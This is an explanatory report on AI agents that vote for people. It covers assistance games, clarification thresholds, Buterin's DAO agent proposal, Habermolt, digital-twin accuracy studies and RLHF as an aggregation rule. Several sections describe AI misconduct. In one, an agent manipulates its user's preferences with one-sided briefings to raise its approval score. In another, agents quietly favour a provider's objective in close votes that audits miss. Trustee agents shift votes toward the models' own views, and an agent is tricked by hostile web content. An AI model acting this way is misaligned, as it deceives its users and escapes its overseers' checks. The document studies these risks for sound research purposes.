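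| *T* | Chance of each next state, given both actions | How votes affect what the group does |
| θ | The person's preferences, hidden from the agent | How much the member wants A, B and C |
| *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) | The reward both players receive | How well the result suits the member |
| *P*₀ | Starting probabilities for states and preferences | The agent's first guess about the member |
| γ | Weight on later rewards, from 0 to 1 | How much next year's votes matter |

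In each round, both players act and see what the other did, and the agent updates its probabilities for θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can act optimally using only the current state and those probabilities. The agent therefore doesn't need to keep a full history of the person's behaviour, as long as it has updated the probabilities correctly.

An example with office supplies shows why a person should choose actions that teach the agent. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the agent watches, and then the agent makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. An agent that expects this behaviour would conclude that the person prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. But if the person makes one of each, worth 1, the agent will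 conclude that they value both equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 at the start but gains 3.2 later. A member who knows that an agent is learning from a practice ballot may also fill it in to teach the agent, and an agent that treats it as an ordinary ballot will misread it.

The game assumes that people know their own preferences, but the experiments on constructed preferences cast doubt on this. The agent also needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to their preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the agent cannot learn this from observation alone.

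### When to ask

Suppose a wrong vote does a member 10 units of harm and having to answer a question does 1. If the agent is 70% sure how the member would vote, voting without asking has an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, the expected harm is only 0.5, so it should vote without asking. In general, an agent that is right with probability *p* should ask when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*, where *L* is the harm from a wrong vote and *c* the harm from a question. In this example, the agent should ask when it is less than 90% sure.

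This calculation holds only if the member's answer is always correct. If people pick the option they prefer only 87% of the time, which is one reading of Jenke and King's surveys, a vote based on the answer will be wrong 13% of the time. The expected loss from asking is then 1 + 1.3 = 2.3, so asking is worthwhile only if the agent is less than 77% sure.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that asks the user a question only if it expects the answer to improve its next action enough to justify asking. A language model lists several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each question it might ask, the assistant simulates the user's answer, revises the weights and estimates how much better its next action would be.

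The assistant was tested in a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as using non-dairy milk. When it could draw on examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of a user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, the assistant satisfied about half, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. The users were simulated, so they never got tired of answering or misunderstood a question in the ways real people do.

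The assistant asks questions whose answers would change what it does, rather than those that would reduce its uncertainty the most. If a ballot has room only for a first choice, learning which project a member likes least may tell the assistant a lot without affecting the vote. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, the assistant also asked less when users could correct it afterwards, because a correction was often less of a burden than a question. Ordinary reasoning models behaved less sensibly, generally asking for fewer clarifications the more they reasoned.

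An agent can also learn more by asking about what a person has overlooked. People who teach a robot attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) designed a robot that asks about the neglected aspects and explains what to consider when answering. In simulations with few questions, targeting those aspects beat a standard method by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned. By the same logic, if a member's instructions mention cost but not location, an agent should ask about two projects that cost the same but are in different places.

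### When preferences change

The original assistance game treats θ as fixed, so old evidence never goes out of date, but a voting agent's evidence does because a member's preferences can change. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that a member prefers B to C, and the preference has a 2% chance of reversing each month. Without new evidence, the agent should be just under 90% sure after three months and 78% sure after a year. If answers are reliable and the costs are as before, it should ask again after three months. The reversal rate is hard to know, and it probably varies between people and topics.

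A contrary answer may be a slip rather than a change in preference. If the agent is still 95% sure that the member prefers B, and the member picks C in a survey, the agent should still be 74% sure of B, assuming people slip 13% of the time. If the member picks C a second time, that falls to 30%. An agent that switched after one contrary answer would mostly be responding to slips, but one that waits for more evidence will vote the wrong way for a while after a real change.

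*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version of the game in which the person's preference can differ in every round and the assistant sees only what the person does. The main model assumes that preferences do not depend on earlier rounds, so they may drift for any outside reason but not because of something the assistant did.

### One vote among many

The ask-or-act calculation assumes that the agent's vote decides the outcome. That assumption causes a problem in large groups, where one vote rarely does. This is an inference from the same arithmetic, not a published finding.

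Suppose the co-operative's 100 members are choosing between A and B, and each member loses 10 if the option they like less wins. If each of the other 99 votes were a coin toss, one vote would change the result about 8% of the time. If an agent is 70% sure what its user wants, the expected loss from voting without asking is 0.3 × 10 × 0.08 = 0.24, well below the loss from asking a question. Even if the agent had no idea what its user wants, the expected loss would be only 0.4, so it would never ask. With 10,000 voters, the 0.4 would fall to 0.04.

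This can harm the group if the agents' mistakes don't cancel out. In the co-operative, 60 members prefer B to A and 40 prefer A to B. If agents vote correctly for 70% of the first group and 95% of the second, perhaps because A's supporters write more about their views, B will get 42 + 2 = 44 votes on average and A will get 56. A will usually win, although most members prefer B. Each agent was right not to ask if we consider only the effect of its own vote. But the group would have lost only 60 if the agents had asked all 60 of B's supporters, whereas it loses a net 200 when A is chosen, because 60 members lose 10 each and 40 gain 10 each.

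An agent could calculate as if its vote were decisive. That restores the 90% threshold, but the agent may then have to ask its user about nearly every proposal. Agents could ask fewer questions by starting with a random sample of members and asking the rest only if the sample's answers differ from the agents' votes. The sample could reveal an error that affects many agents, but it wouldn't help a member whose agent is wrong in some unusual way. Some members will also mind being misrepresented even when the wrong vote doesn't change the result.

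### Buterin's voting agents

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal voting agents for DAOs. He considers limited attention the main weakness of both DAOs and democracies, because participants face thousands of decisions and lack the time or expertise for most of them. He also thinks delegation leaves supporters with no influence once they choose a delegate.

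A month earlier, Buterin had warned that people asked to make decisions every week participate eagerly for the first month and then lose interest, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*. If he is right, each question makes people less willing to answer the next, so the cost of a question is not a constant 1.

*Personal AI agents could solve DAO failures* summarises the February proposal. An agent would infer its user's preferences from their writing, conversation history and direct statements, and cast all their votes. If it was unsure how the user would vote and considered the issue important, it would give them the relevant context and ask. These two conditions correspond to *p* and *L* in the calculation above. The agent would have to judge importance by how much the result matters, because almost no issue would qualify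 if it went by how much one vote could change.

Before agents vote, other software would summarise what participants think, identify common ground and give each person or their agent a chance to respond. Buterin argues that a group can't reach good decisions by averaging opinions that people formed using only their own information.

Since agents would hold much personal information, the proposal relies on cryptography to protect it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would let people prove they are eligible to vote without revealing who they are. Organisations now leave confidential matters such as pay to a few powerful people, partly because information shared with every voter would not stay secret. Under the proposal, users would submit their agents to a sealed computation, where each agent would see the secret information and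 output only its decision. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* mentions two tools for this, secure hardware and multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without seeing each other's data.

The sealed computation would also make agents harder to monitor. A user who sees a surprising vote but not the information behind it can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or learned something important.

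Buterin opposes government by AI, which he calls dystopian. In a talk the following month, *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026), he said that people should limit what their agents may do and decide when an agent needs confirmation from its user or from an independent model. He gave the example of an agent that holds someone's private key so it can buy coffee and is tricked by something on the internet. He also worried that a few similar models could pull everyone's views in the same direction.

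### What happened on Habermolt

Habermolt, the public deliberation website introduced earlier, offers some evidence on how such agents behave. An agent keeps a free-text memory of what it considers worth recording from its interviews. At intervals chosen by the user, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed statements, and may add its own statement if an important position is missing. The site picks the winning statement by the Schulze method. It places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review their rankings.

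Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent first interviews them on that topic. Low and colleagues compared opinions from the same deliberation using a standard measure of text similarity.

| How the opinion was written | Number of opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| By a Habermolt agent from memory | 766 | 0.745 |
| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 107 | 0.747 |
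| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own view of a topic replaces what the agent knows about its user. Agents with longer memories wrote slightly more similar opinions, so more information about the user didn't help. Agents hosted elsewhere presumably used a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar, which fits Buterin's worry.

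Similar opinions may be accurate, because the users may really agree. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who choose to discuss a topic may have more distinctive views on it. A better test would ask users for their opinion before showing them what their agent had written.

Habermolt users can edit everything their agent produces, and each week the site emails them the recent action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. But only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Those who did look might still have missed errors, given how many altered answers people accepted in the choice blindness experiments. An agent therefore shouldn't treat silence as approval, or avoid asking its user a question because the user could correct the vote later.

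When a user revises an opinion, the site cannot determine whether the agent made an error or the user changed their mind. If the agent made an error, the opinions it wrote on similar topics were probably wrong from the start too. If the user changed their mind, the older opinions were accurate when the agent wrote them. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was, though people whose views have shifted may misremember what they used to think. A correction usually updates the agent's memory, but the site does not change existing opinions in other deliberations. Users have to find those themselves, and there are more to find when the agent is more active.

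Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of writing a group statement, using ten deliberations. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged the results. For representativeness, they assessed whether each participant would prefer the statement to a baseline that a single model had written from everyone's opinions. For actionability, they scored the statement from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

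| Method | Preferred to the baseline (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) | Actionability (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Habermolt's own method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Single model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that designers must trade a statement's specificity against how well it represents the group. Some people will reject a statement that names who should do what, and by when, while a statement everybody can accept tends to be vague. But the judges disagree about the size of the trade-off. The Anthropic model rated the specific statement only six points less representative than Habermolt's own, which seems a small loss for a much more useful proposal. Low and colleagues also suggest rewriting the winning statement to make it more specific, though the group would then adopt a text that nobody had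 ranked.

### Agents that change what people want

A user who reads the winning statement on Habermolt may come to agree with it. Low and colleagues point out that deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, but that the site can't distinguish changes it caused from those caused by outside events or the passage of time.

Such influence is more worrying when the agent benefits from it. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), citing research by Carroll and colleagues, note in *Welfare-Opaque Income* that the incentives of recommender systems can affect people's preferences. A voting agent could have a similar incentive if its developer scored it by how often users approved of its votes. It could raise its score by learning what its user wants, or by persuading the user to want what it has predicted. If a member were torn between B and C, a one-sided briefing for B would make the vote easier to predict,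 and the member would sincerely approve of the result.

The assistance games described above leave out this problem. In the original game, preferences never change, and in the version where they do, the assistant doesn't influence them. If it did, an agent trying to satisfy its user might do best by encouraging whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy.

Developers could look for this effect by giving agents to a random half of a group and comparing how opinions change in each half. A difference would show that the agents influence opinions, but developers would still face Baum's problem of telling acceptable influence from unacceptable, both for a single user and for a whole society.

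### Agents that also serve a provider

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim that artificial agents fail only through ignorance. This holds if the company that supplies the agent wants what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues study the case where the company wants something different. Their agent ranks each possible action by *Û* + *b*, where *Û* is its estimate of the user's welfare and *b* is anything else it takes into account, such as a platform's profits.

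One study tested five language models on choices about how much someone should work. Each option listed weekly hours, after-tax income, unmet needs, fatigue and an overall score. When told to serve the user faithfully, the models always picked the option with the highest score. When the instructions included a conflicting objective, Claude mostly kept to that option, GLM tended to choose lower earnings, GPT-mini tended to choose higher earnings, and Qwen sometimes chose higher earnings and sometimes lower. The increases by GPT-mini and Qwen were mostly for people with low incomes. A user who switched models could therefore get a different compromise from the same instructions.

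Zhang and colleagues also prove that a government could see the same incomes and the same responses to a tax from agents that serve their users well and agents that do not. Voting records have a similar weakness. Suppose a member's utility is 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, and a provider that would profit from C adds 0.2 to C's score. The agent will vote for C. When the member prefers another option to C by more than 0.2, the agent will vote as the member wishes, so it will pass any check that uses only clear cases. But 16 such votes for C would be enough for it to beat B, as in the earlier example of delegation.

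Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers could report their agents' objectives and give auditors access. A second model could also check the votes, as Buterin proposes, but it would need to come from a company with no interest in the result. It should focus on close decisions, where a small bias does the most damage.

### Wishes or long-term interests

A perfectly loyal agent would still have to choose between voting as its user would and voting for what seems best for the user. *From Delegates to Trustees* compared the two roles using four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic and 100 fictional American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes or a no would be for the voter in the short and the long term, then combined the estimates:

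*U* = α × short-term utility + (1 − α) × long-term utility

If a yes scores 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no scores 60 and 50, the trustee votes no when α is above 0.5 and yes when it is below. Another version used estimates for six five-year periods and gave less weight to later periods.

The researchers also asked each model for its own position on every policy, without giving it a voter profile. The table shows how often votes matched that default position on issues where experts disagree, such as immigration and the minimum wage.

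| | Delegate | Trustee focused on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

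The trustee agents moved most votes towards the models' own views, which tended to be liberal, and Republicans' votes moved furthest. If many people used such agents, a few companies' models could change the result of an election while every agent was presented as acting in its user's interest.

On five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccination and climate change, the trustees' votes were usually closer to the expert view. Among Republican voters, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. This doesn't show that the models reasoned well about anyone's interests, because their default positions matched the experts' on all five subjects, and moving towards those defaults would have produced the same improvement. A fairer test would include subjects on which a model's default is wrong. Since the voters were fictional, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted them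 correctly or whether the trustees' votes would have made them better off.

An agent could use both methods without giving the trustee a vote. It would vote as its user wishes, but if it estimated that the opposite vote would better serve the user's long-term interests, it would explain why and ask before voting. The user would still make the decision but would have to answer an extra question. The model's own views would still influence which questions people get, and in this experiment Republicans would have received far more than Democrats.

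## How well do AI stand-ins reproduce individuals, and do their errors change the result?

When an agent stands in for a real person rather than a fictional voter, researchers can check whether it predicted that person correctly. They usually build a digital twin from data about the person, ask both the same new questions, and compare the answers. Results vary widely between studies, partly because the studies use different models and questions and partly because they measure success differently.

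### Four measures

For questions with separate options, *raw accuracy* is the share of the twin's answers that match the person's. For rating scales, researchers often give partial credit by dividing the distance between the two answers by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the answers are one step apart out of a possible six, so the twin scores 83%.

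Partial credit makes high scores easy to get. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100, a program that answers 50 for everyone is off by 25 points on average and scores 75%. Lopsided questions have a similar effect. If 90 of the co-operative's 100 members want a bicycle shed, an agent that votes yes for everyone is right 90% of the time, but wrong about all ten members who object.

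*Relative accuracy* divides raw accuracy by how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. If people give the same answer 80% of the time and their twins match them 68% of the time, the twins' relative accuracy is 85%. The adjustment is reasonable, because a twin can't be expected to match answers that people don't repeat. But it also raises the score of a program that uses no information about the individuals. Relative accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose, as before, that people pick the option they prefer 87% of the time, so that two of their answers agree 77% of the time. An agent that always chose the option each person prefers would match 87% of answers, for a relative accuracy of 112%.

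*Correlation across people* measures whether the twins of people who give higher answers also give higher answers. It is 1 if the two sets of answers lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if the twins' answers don't reflect differences between people. Some studies instead calculate a correlation across questions for each person, which is an easier test because a twin can do well just by giving typical answers, such as rating parks above parking fines.

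*Spread* is the standard deviation of the twins' answers divided by that of the people's answers. A value below 1 means the twins' answers vary less than the people's.

### Interviews with 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

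The first analysis used OpenAI's GPT-4o and produced the field's best-known figure, a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that twins based only on demographic details reached about 70%, so the interviews added roughly 15 points.

Park's team has since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The last column below shows each accuracy divided by the retest figure.

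| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

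A predictor can therefore reach a relative accuracy of 75% without knowing anything about individuals. Always predicting the most common answer falls about 20 points short of people's own consistency. Demographic details closed only one point of that gap, while interviews and survey answers together closed more than 13.

A comparison with a generic twin, which had no information about the person, confirms that twins given interviews and survey answers captured something about individuals. They matched their own person 73% of the time and the generic twin 64% of the time. Twins based on demographics matched their own person 61% of the time and the generic twin 75% of the time.

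Much shorter interviews might do nearly as well. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and evidence from which the model could infer the answer to about four in ten.

The twins were much worse at predicting what people did with money. In the games, their predictions were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone, and extra information about the person did not help. They tended to pick whatever earned the most. The twins' political attitudes also followed ideology too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants and 0.38 among the best-informed twins. A conservative who supports one left-wing policy is therefore at particular risk of having an agent that votes against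 it.

Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, but only after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### Old twins, new questions

A group based mainly at Columbia University reached a much less favourable result using Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from these answers were 71.7% accurate on questions held back from the same dataset, or about 88% in relative accuracy.

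Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The twins ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
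| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| All answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Most of the 75% accuracy comes from partial credit and from the model's general knowledge of how people answer. The full twins and those based on demographics did not differ in accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the correlations show that the 500 answers helped the model slightly in telling people apart. The twins' answers also varied too little on 94% of the outcomes.

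Correlations were especially low for political questions, which is discouraging if twins are meant to vote on people's behalf. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

A correlation of 0.2 may be partly due to the data. Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical model on some participants' answers to each new question and used it to predict the other participants' answers. The model needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins, and with 650 its correlation was still below 0.29.

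The two projects differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. The later Stanford analysis used a newer model and had interviews to draw on. Its survey questions also came from a famous questionnaire that may have been in the models' training data, and the twins that used survey answers were given the person's answers to related questions from the same questionnaire. The Columbia questions covered many unrelated subjects and were mostly new, as a co-operative's proposals usually would be.

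Newer models still reproduce individuals imperfectly. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models on the Twin-2K-500 data and found accuracies of 68% to 72%. Most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The newest DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, was less accurate than a version from early 2025, though it reproduced 11 of 16 known experimental effects, compared with 7 for the older model. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that many models with a low average error were mostly predicting how people in general would score.

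Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 do better with groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), they correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in opinion surveys 83% and 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. But an agent can't work out how a particular pensioner would vote just from knowing that older people are more likely to oppose a policy.

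### Choosing between policies in Brazil

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a test closer to voting, which Gudiño-Rosero carried out with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo and first published in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to choose between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers to predict the choices of the other half.

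The best model, Meta's LLaMA-2, predicted 77% of the choices correctly and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 70%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The models received only each person's demographic details and political orientation, and none of their earlier choices, so they were not full digital twins.

A simpler method is to assume that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The language models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also predicted choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do, with 65% to 77% accuracy.

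But all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than those without. Some models also changed their prediction more than 30% of the time when the same two policies appeared in the opposite order.

The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The researchers calculated each policy's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won, which is related to the Borda count. They then estimated the win rates for all 267 people from a small sample. Estimates from a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in win rates between policies. Adding a model's predicted choices for about 50 more people raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

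Thirteen people made too few choices to rank 67 policies reliably. Each policy appeared in about 13 comparisons, so chance alone could easily shift its win rate by 14 points. The models' predictions removed some of that noise. A simpler statistical method might have removed some of it too, and comparing the results with the raw sample doesn't rule that out.

### Right totals from wrong individuals

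A system can get the total right while misrepresenting many people. Suppose 60 of the co-operative's 100 members prefer B to A and the other 40 prefer A. A program casts 60 votes for B and 40 for A, but assigns them to members at random. The total is correct, but on average only 52% of the votes match what the member would want (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Some tests measure only totals. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs international public consultations on AI, describes one. A model receives a demographic profile, such as young urban women in the United States, and the percentages of that group who gave each answer to several questions. It then predicts the percentages for a new question. CIP presents the framework as a way to check whether a model represents groups fairly and whether people can trust it as their personal agent.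 The framework is well suited to the first purpose, but the random program above shows why it can't establish the second.

Predicting a vote's outcome is an even weaker test. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and had it vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, while the average human voter was on the winning side 76.6% of the time. Capponi and colleagues take this as support for using such an agent in place of an average voter.

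Always voting yes would match the result whenever a proposal passed, so it would do as well as the paper's agent if about 92% of the proposals passed. The paper gives no pass rate, but most of the votes were very one-sided, with the winning option receiving an average of 94% of the voting power. In 156 contested votes, where the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power, the agent matched the result only 54% of the time. For contested proposals with two options, it matched the result 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about nine points, so it may have done no better than a coin toss.

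The agent also did not represent a particular person; it was instructed to pick the option that would most help the organisation grow in the long term. Agreeing with the result more often than human voters do would not make a personal agent better, because an agent for someone who is often in the minority should often vote for the losing option.

### Agents that people trusted

People could in principle catch their AI agents' mistakes if they helped to build the agents. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in Britain, using GPT-5. Each participant completed a survey about their home, values and personality, and the model used the answers to write a description of them. In an interview lasting about an hour, participants corrected the description, compared the agent's answers to questions about household energy with their own, and refined the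 agent when it was wrong. Later, participants and agents separately answered questions about new situations.

Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But on the new questions, some agents took the same side as their person every time, while at least one disagreed almost every time. The participants did not see these results. They had mostly seen their agent give good answers in the interview, often after they had corrected it.

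The agents did best on questions where the participants agreed, and a generic answer would also have been right on those questions. They never chose the neutral option, although people sometimes did. One question asked whether electric cars should charge more slowly when little renewable power is available. Whenever an agent and the participant it represented took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the participant was against. Participants worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents focused on the benefits to the electricity grid.

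These patterns are only suggestive because the sample was 12 people. Some disagreements may also have arisen because people's views on an unfamiliar subject were unsettled. A few participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds during the interviews. A participant who sees only one agent also cannot notice when everyone else's agent is making the same mistake.

### When errors cancel out

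Whether the agents' mistakes change the result depends on their direction more than on their number. Suppose again that 60 of the co-operative's 100 members prefer B to A, and that each agent independently has a 25% chance of voting the wrong way. B can expect 45 votes from its own supporters and 10 from A's, or 55 in total. In general, if a share *s* of members prefer B and agents are wrong with probability *e*, B's expected share is

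½ + (1 − 2*e*)(*s* − ½).

An error rate of 25% therefore halves B's expected lead but does not reverse it. With 100 members, B's total varies around 55 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 4.3 votes, so B loses about 10% of the time and ties about 5%. With 10,000 members, B's expected total is 5,500 votes with a standard deviation of 43, so the chance that it loses is practically zero.

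Now suppose that agents make fewer mistakes, but all in the same direction. They represent every A supporter correctly but vote for A on behalf of one in five B supporters. This moves 12 votes, so A wins by 52 to 48. The agents are right about 88% of the members, compared with 75% before, yet they reverse the result every time. The same happens with 10,000 members, where A wins by 5,200 to 4,800.

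Errors can also be correlated without always favouring the same side. Agents that run on the same model may all misread a proposal in A's favour one week and in B's favour the next. If the correlation between any two agents' votes is ρ, the variance of B's share among *n* members is

0.1875 × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ].

Only the first term in the brackets shrinks as the group grows. If ρ is only 0.05, which would be hard to notice by comparing two agents, B's share has a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points even in the largest group. An unlimited number of such agents would estimate the total about as accurately as 20 independent ones. The table assumes that B's share follows a bell curve in this case.

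| How the agents err | Members represented correctly | B loses outright, 100 members | B loses outright, 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% wrong, independently | 75% | 10% | Practically never |
| 25% wrong, with a correlation of 0.05 | 75% | 30% | 30% |
| One in five B supporters turned towards A | 88% | Always | Always |

### Which kind of error do real twins make?

The evidence suggests that twins share much of their error. If they erred independently and equally in both directions, the average answer of a large group of twins would be close to that of the people they represent. In the Columbia studies, the two averages differed by about 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 64% of outcomes. For example, the twins were more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts were. Peng and colleagues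 calculate that the twins' average was about as accurate as the average answer of ten real people.

A rough calculation shows that a shift of 0.35 standard deviations could overturn any majority smaller than about 64%. Suppose the strength of members' preference for B over A follows a bell curve, and everyone above zero votes for B. If 60% vote for B, the average member is 0.25 standard deviations above zero, and moving everyone 0.35 standard deviations towards A would cut B's share to 46%. In the Stanford analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, the average shift for the best-informed twins was 0.16 standard deviations, which could overturn majorities of up to about 56%. About half of all shifts might favour the side that was going to win anyway, and those would only exaggerate its margin.

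Too little spread would not change the winner in this simple model, but it would make the minority look smaller. If the twins' spread were 0.7, as it was for the Stanford twins based on demographics, B's share would rise from 60% to 64%.

Park and colleagues also looked for political bias across 92 questions and found almost none in the best-informed twins. This suggests that these twins don't favour one party overall, but they could still skew a vote on a single proposal, because errors that favour liberals on some questions and conservatives on others can cancel out in the average.

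Using several companies' models would help only if their mistakes differ, which the similar opinions on Habermolt give some reason to doubt.

### Checking with a sample

The random sample suggested earlier to reveal shared errors can also correct the total. Suppose a co-operative has 10,000 members, and their agents vote for A on behalf of one in five B supporters, so that A leads by 52% to 48%. The co-operative picks 100 members at random and asks them how they would vote. On average, 12 will say B although their agent voted for A, and none will say A when their agent voted for B. Adding those 12 points to B's share gives the correct figure of 60%, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

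Asking the same 100 members and ignoring the agents would also give 60% on average, but with a margin of about 10 points. The agents make the estimate more precise because they are right about most people, and the sample corrects their shared bias. Less accurate agents help much less. If 25% of them erred independently, the corrected estimate would have a margin of about 10 points, no better than polling the 100 members without agents. The sample has to be random, because members who volunteer to check their agents may differ from those who don't.

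The correction applies only to the total. About 1,200 members would still be recorded as voting for a project they opposed, and the sample would identify about a dozen of them.

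## What rule is hidden in a model trained on many people's comparisons?

A co-operative that counts votes has to agree on a counting rule, but developers who train a language model on many people's judgments can combine those people's preferences without realising that they are using a rule. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the formula a training program minimises acts as an aggregation rule, often without anyone examining the values behind it.

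### From comparisons to scores

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, so that its scores predict people's picks as well as possible. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula for this. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

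The reward model has no information about who made each comparison, so training treats two people who disagree like one person who sometimes makes mistakes. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argues that this makes sense if everyone is estimating the same truth, but not if people have different values.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores put the options in the order of the Borda count, provided that people compare every pair equally often and each option can have any score. The reason is a property of the best fit that Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, trace to a 1957 paper by Ford. For every option *x*, the model predicts the right total number of wins:

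wins of *x* = sum over all rivals *y* of (comparisons of *x* with *y*) × P(*x* over *y*)

If B has a higher score than C, the formula gives B a better chance against A than C has, and a better than even chance against C. With equal numbers of comparisons, B's predicted total is therefore higher than C's, and so is its actual total. In the co-operative, the best fit looks like this:

| Pair | Members who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
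|---|---|---|
| B over A | 60% | 65% |
| C over A | 60% | 55% |
| B over C | 65% | 60% |

The model is wrong about every pair, but it gets each option's average win rate right. In both columns, B wins 62.5% of its comparisons, C wins 47.5% and A wins 40%, which is the Borda order.

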